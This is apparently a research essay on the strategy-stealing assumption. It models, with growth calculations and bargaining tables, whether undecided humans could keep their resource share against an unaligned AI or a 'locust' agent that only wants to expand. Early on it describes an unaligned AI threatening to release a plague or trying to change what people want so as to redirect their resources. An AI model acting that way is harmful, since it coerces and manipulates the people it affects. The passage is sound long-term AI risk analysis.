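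AIs with simple goals may also find it easier to cooperate. Two AIs that can write their goals as formulas could agree on a weighted mixture and act as one from then on. Ninety-nine groups of undecided people have no formulas to mix, so they need votes, rules and trusted officials to manage what they own together. Christiano thinks people already have reasonable ways of doing this and doesn't expect coordination to be a big problem.

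Undecided people are also vulnerable because they must stay alive and think clearly until they decide. An AI that wants paperclips loses nothing it values if a plague kills everyone, so it can threaten to release one. It can also try to change what people want, which would redirect everything they own. People could protect themselves by going into cold storage or by talking to others only under strict controls, but most would hate doing either.

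People also spend resources on the present. In Christiano's example, an AI holds 1% of the world's resources and devotes all of it to the long-term future, while people devote a tenth of theirs. The AI might then get about 10% of the long-term influence. Christiano calls this a one-time advantage and suggests that a majority might recover it by taxing savers.

Whether it happens only once depends on how people spend. Suppose they put a tenth of their 99 units into a fund that grows as fast as the AI's resources, and live on the rest. The fund will always be 9.9 times as large as the AI's holdings. If they instead spend part of the whole stock's growth every year, the AI gains on them every year.

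### Growth of 8 percent against 10 percent

Suppose a flexible group starts with 99 times a rival's resources. Both could grow by 10 percent a period, but the group uses a fifth of its growth for other things and so grows by only 8 percent. They draw level after *n* periods, when

99 × 1.08ⁿ = 1.10ⁿ,

so *n* = ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.08), or about 250. The rival has 1 percent of the total at the start, 6 percent after 100 periods and 28 percent after 200.

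By the time the two parties draw level, the group's own resources have grown more than 200 million-fold, so physical limits start to matter. The Sun gives off about 2.2 billion times as much energy as the Earth receives. If the two parties start out using all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and their resources are proportional to their energy, they will be using the Sun's whole output after roughly 270 or 280 periods.

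| Rival's growth per period | Periods until they draw level | Rival's share when they use the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|
| 8.1% | about 5,000 | 1.3% |
| 9% | about 500 | 12% |
| 10% | about 250 | 58% |

A small gap in growth between rivals does little harm before the Sun's energy runs short. After that, nobody can keep growing exponentially for long, because the volume of space spacecraft can reach increases only with the cube of travel time.

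Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers what could make one economy pull away from others after AI has automated most work. The main possibility is that growth speeds up as an economy gets larger. In a simple version, output at time *t* is

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the starting output and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *kY*, so an economy 99 times as large grows 99 times as fast. By the time the formula takes the larger economy to infinity, which no real economy could reach, the smaller one has grown by about 1 percent. Growth of this kind would help the flexible group, but only if its members acted as a single economy. If they split into 99 separate ones, as in the standard illustration of strategy-stealing, each would be no larger than the rival.

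Copying tends to close a gap, because a party that is behind can adopt technologies that the leader had to discover. Forethought thinks a leading country could prevent this only with a large, coordinated effort, since its companies would want to sell abroad and buyers could reverse-engineer any chip or robot they bought. A rival with 1 percent of the world's resources would probably also need goods that the majority makes, so the majority could slow it by refusing to sell. But a small party with new technology can gain a lot before others catch up, as Britain did during the industrial revolution, when its share of world output rose eightfold.

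Copying removes only the part of the gap that comes from knowledge. Hanson (2008) models a race to colonise space in which, after a million years of research, technology has almost stopped improving and is about equally available to everyone. The racers still differ in what they are willing to do. A group that leaves hillsides untouched and spends resources on its members' comfort will grow more slowly than one that does neither, however much it learns.

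### When a large share is not enough

The outcome might be poor even if undecided people kept their 99%. In the discussion of Christiano's post, Wei Dai objected that some very important decisions may have to come early, in terms of how much thinking the parties have done rather than how many years have passed. In some bargains, for example, a party that commits before working out the other side's position gets better terms than one that has worked it out and can see that it must give way. People who used enormous amounts of computation to win a race for resources might lose the chance to make such commitments, even if the race took only a few years.

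Finnveden replied that only some kinds of thinking use up this kind of time. An AI can design better cooling for its computers without learning anything about how other civilisations would bargain. If competition on Earth taught it about bargaining, people could forbid it from dealing with other civilisations and later replace it with an AI that had learned none of this. The reply works well for engineering but less well for rivalry itself, because an AI could hardly hold off other AIs for decades without learning how they bargain.

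Christiano did not answer this objection directly, but he responded to related ones. Dai pointed out that the assumption is a good guide to action only if flexible influence gets people most of what they want. Christiano replied that he meant the assumption as a premise for other arguments, and agreed that the aim of making it true needs a different name. Dai also thought it too glib to dismiss the AI's advantage as happening only once, since a single loss could deprive people of much of the universe's potential value. Christiano shared the worry that people may not understand or care about the long term, and added that some might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

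Dai also doubted that an AI following its users' short-term wishes could compete with one that plans far ahead. Someone playing chess against a superhuman AI may see that the AI's position is improving and still have no idea what to do about it, short of letting another AI choose every move. Christiano answered that users need not give narrow orders, such as to start a car company. They could ask their AI to gain flexible influence and leave them in control of it. The AI could then look for plans as effectively as its rival and, even if it understood nothing about its users, choose one that would help with many long-term goals.

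This answer assumes that such a plan leaves the resources in a useful form. That assumption fails if the plan is to copy a rival that turns all its ore into rails. Dai noticed this difficulty but set it aside because the copying was supposed to be temporary, ending within perhaps 1,000 years, before anyone had reached most of the universe's resources. That is a good reply for other galaxies but not for Mercury, because machines could strip its surface in less than a century.

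### Values that prize consumption

In the July 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, Carlsmith assumes that AIs do nearly all the work and reliably do what their owners want. People could then lose every job to AI and still decide what the AIs work for, just as someone can hire a guard to protect their children without being good at guarding. The remaining danger is that good values are themselves a competitive disadvantage.

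Carlsmith separates this danger from ordinary wasteful competition. If two parties burn most of their resources racing to a galaxy that both would rather approach slowly, both gain from an agreement to slow down. But a party whose values give it an advantage may have no reason to agree.

The clearest example is an agent Carlsmith calls a "locust", which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent sooner, and count that as a success. An AI that wanted paperclips would not, because it would lose the material for them, and it would welcome a truce. Undecided people can't copy the locust without destroying what they are trying to keep, and they can't offer it anything it would prefer.

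Milder differences could also matter. An agent that never asks whether its methods cause suffering may move faster than one that stops to check. A commenter on the talk added that a race to launch space probes could put people who want to reflect first at a disadvantage. This would include people who are undecided.

Locusts could arise even if nobody set out to create them. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* argues that when many groups within a civilisation compete to expand, those that care most about expanding will come to control the most resources. One reader thought this selection pressure was fairly weak, because it needs many parties competing over a long period. Fixing the civilisation's values early would also end the pressure, but undecided people are trying to avoid fixing them early.

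The usual remedy is to restrict competition, such as by forbidding anyone to create locusts or by limiting space settlement, population growth and weapons. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need a lot of this restriction, and he finds that frightening. An authority that suppressed every possible competitor would need extraordinary foresight. It would also have to keep its own values from going wrong while still letting people learn and change their minds, and it could easily become stagnant or tyrannical.

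Carlsmith is also unsure how bad a world of locusts would be. Locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, so they would be conscious if every intelligent mind that can reflect on itself is conscious. Another commenter put the chance that defence will be easier than attack in space at perhaps 80%, and estimated that leaving locusts alone would lose about 20% of the future's value. If these estimates are right, undecided people have less to fear from locusts than from an authority strong enough to stop all locusts, since that authority could also stop people from choosing for themselves.

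### Expanding first and deciding later

In 2012 Carl Shulman argued that locusts would have almost no advantage over people who wanted to fill the universe with happy lives. Those people could expand just as fast and start creating happy lives only once they had reached the most distant galaxies available. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* calls this the "convergent preemptive colonization argument" and accepts that it weakens selection for expansionist values.

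A self-replicating probe already has to carry a lot of information for navigation and manufacturing. Shulman suggested that adding instructions for what to do afterwards might slow it by a trillionth. Over a journey of 10 billion light years, the probe would fall a hundredth of a light year behind, a delay of less than four days. The instructions could simply be to obey later orders, with no goal specified. Postponing the decision would therefore slow the probe as little as carrying a decision already made.

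Even this handicap would eventually decide an endless race, but the expansion of the universe limits how far anyone can go. Probes can also check their instructions against spare copies to keep their goals from drifting. Shulman accepted that people would at first burn resources for extra speed, as locusts do. They could burn less as unclaimed places ran out, and would have no reason to burn the last galaxies they settled.

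How much they would have to burn depends on the speed of the probes. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent of the speed of light takes about 3.5 times as much energy per kilogram and saves less than 1 percent of the travel time. A locust therefore gains very little by burning everything if probes that use little energy can already travel at 99 percent of the speed of light, but it might nearly double its speed if those probes reach only half the speed of light.

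Some values could also rule out a necessary step. A reader of *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* imagined that the only route to the most advanced technology involved running programs that suffer. People who refused that route would lose to those who took it, but if there were many routes, refusing one would be only a small disadvantage.

Shulman's argument is weaker within the Solar System. To expand there, machines have to turn part of a planet or some asteroids into solar collectors, so expanding already converts some matter. People who might want Mercury left alone can't use its material to expand and decide later whether to preserve it.

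Timing also matters far more for collectors than for distant galaxies, which people can leave for centuries and lose little if nobody else is going there. Under Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, collector area grows about 670-fold every five years, or about 3.7-fold a year. A rival that invested only one ninety-ninth as much as the flexible group would match its collector area by starting three and a half years earlier. The leader could then build closer to the Sun and shade everyone else's collectors. But if heat limits how fast anyone can launch material, growth stops being exponential and a few years' head start is worth much less.

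Forethought leaves open whether the race for space would have a single winner. A country with 60 percent of the world's output might get 60 percent of the Solar System's resources, or more than 90 percent if being first matters enough. Even a proportional division could make a temporary lead permanent, because the leader would still own the resources after others caught up technologically. The head start might come from ordinary business, such as running AI in space. Elon Musk has claimed that space will be the cheapest place to do this within two or three years, but Forethought treats his claim with caution.

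Staying flexible about the final goal is therefore only a small disadvantage in a race, but starting to expand late may be a larger one. Undecided people can keep their share without converting anything only if their rivals also hold back.

### Agreements to hold back

A simple model shows how much an agreement could save. A majority holds 99 units and a rival holds 1, and they compete for an unclaimed resource worth 100. Each side burns some of its holdings to expand, and wins a share of the resource equal to its share of everything burned. The rival burns all it has. If the majority burns *b*, it ends up with

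99 − b + 100b/(b + 1),

which is largest when *b* is 9.

| What the majority does | Majority ends with | Rival ends with | Rival's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns everything, as the rival does | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| Burns 9 | 180 | 10 | 5% |
| Agrees that nobody burns anything, and gives the rival 15 | 185 | 15 | 7.5% |
| Keeps the rival out of the race, at a cost of 10 | 189 | 1 | 0.5% |

The majority can keep its 99 percent share by copying the rival, as the strategy-stealing assumption requires, but it then ends up with little more than half of what it could have had by letting its share fall. Both sides do better still with an agreement, but the majority can't insist on dividing everything in proportion to their starting shares, because that would give the rival 2 and it can get 10 by racing. The rival's willingness to burn everything gets it better terms than its size would. A locust would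 refuse any such agreement, because it wants to burn things for its own sake.

The parties could agree to limit the total area of solar collectors until a fixed date. They would need good inspectors, because at 3.7-fold growth a year, a cheat who secretly began with a thousandth of the permitted area could reach the limit in a little over five years. The limit should also cover machines that build other machines, since these determine how quickly anyone could break the agreement.

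Rivals could divide unclaimed resources before anyone is able to reach them. If everyone respected the claims, nobody would gain by arriving first, so nobody would need to burn resources for speed. A rival with a settled goal could convert its part immediately, while undecided people left theirs unconverted. This would not satisfy someone who wanted every planet left as it is.

Christiano suggests that groups could also pool resources for a future lottery. They would have time to become wiser, and could bargain over how to use the resources before anyone knew who would win. He also suggests letting members vote to overrule certain uses of what they own together.

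Christiano also points out that a large majority can stop a harmful minority instead of copying it. In the model, keeping the rival out is better than racing it if the majority gives up less than 19 to do so, and better than giving the rival 15 if it gives up less than 14. This loss is likely to be smallest early on, while the rival is still small. Undecided people may therefore have to agree on what to forbid long before they agree on what they want.

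Using a majority's power in this way could set a dangerous precedent. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy, of whom 51 form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Forethought replies that a shared ideology, a common government or commitments enforced by AI could hold the bloc together. Undecided people can't rely on a shared ideology, and a commitment that nobody can ever revoke would itself close off options. A ban on converting unclaimed matter before a fixed date would require less of them, because it would expire and they wouldn't have to agree on a goal.
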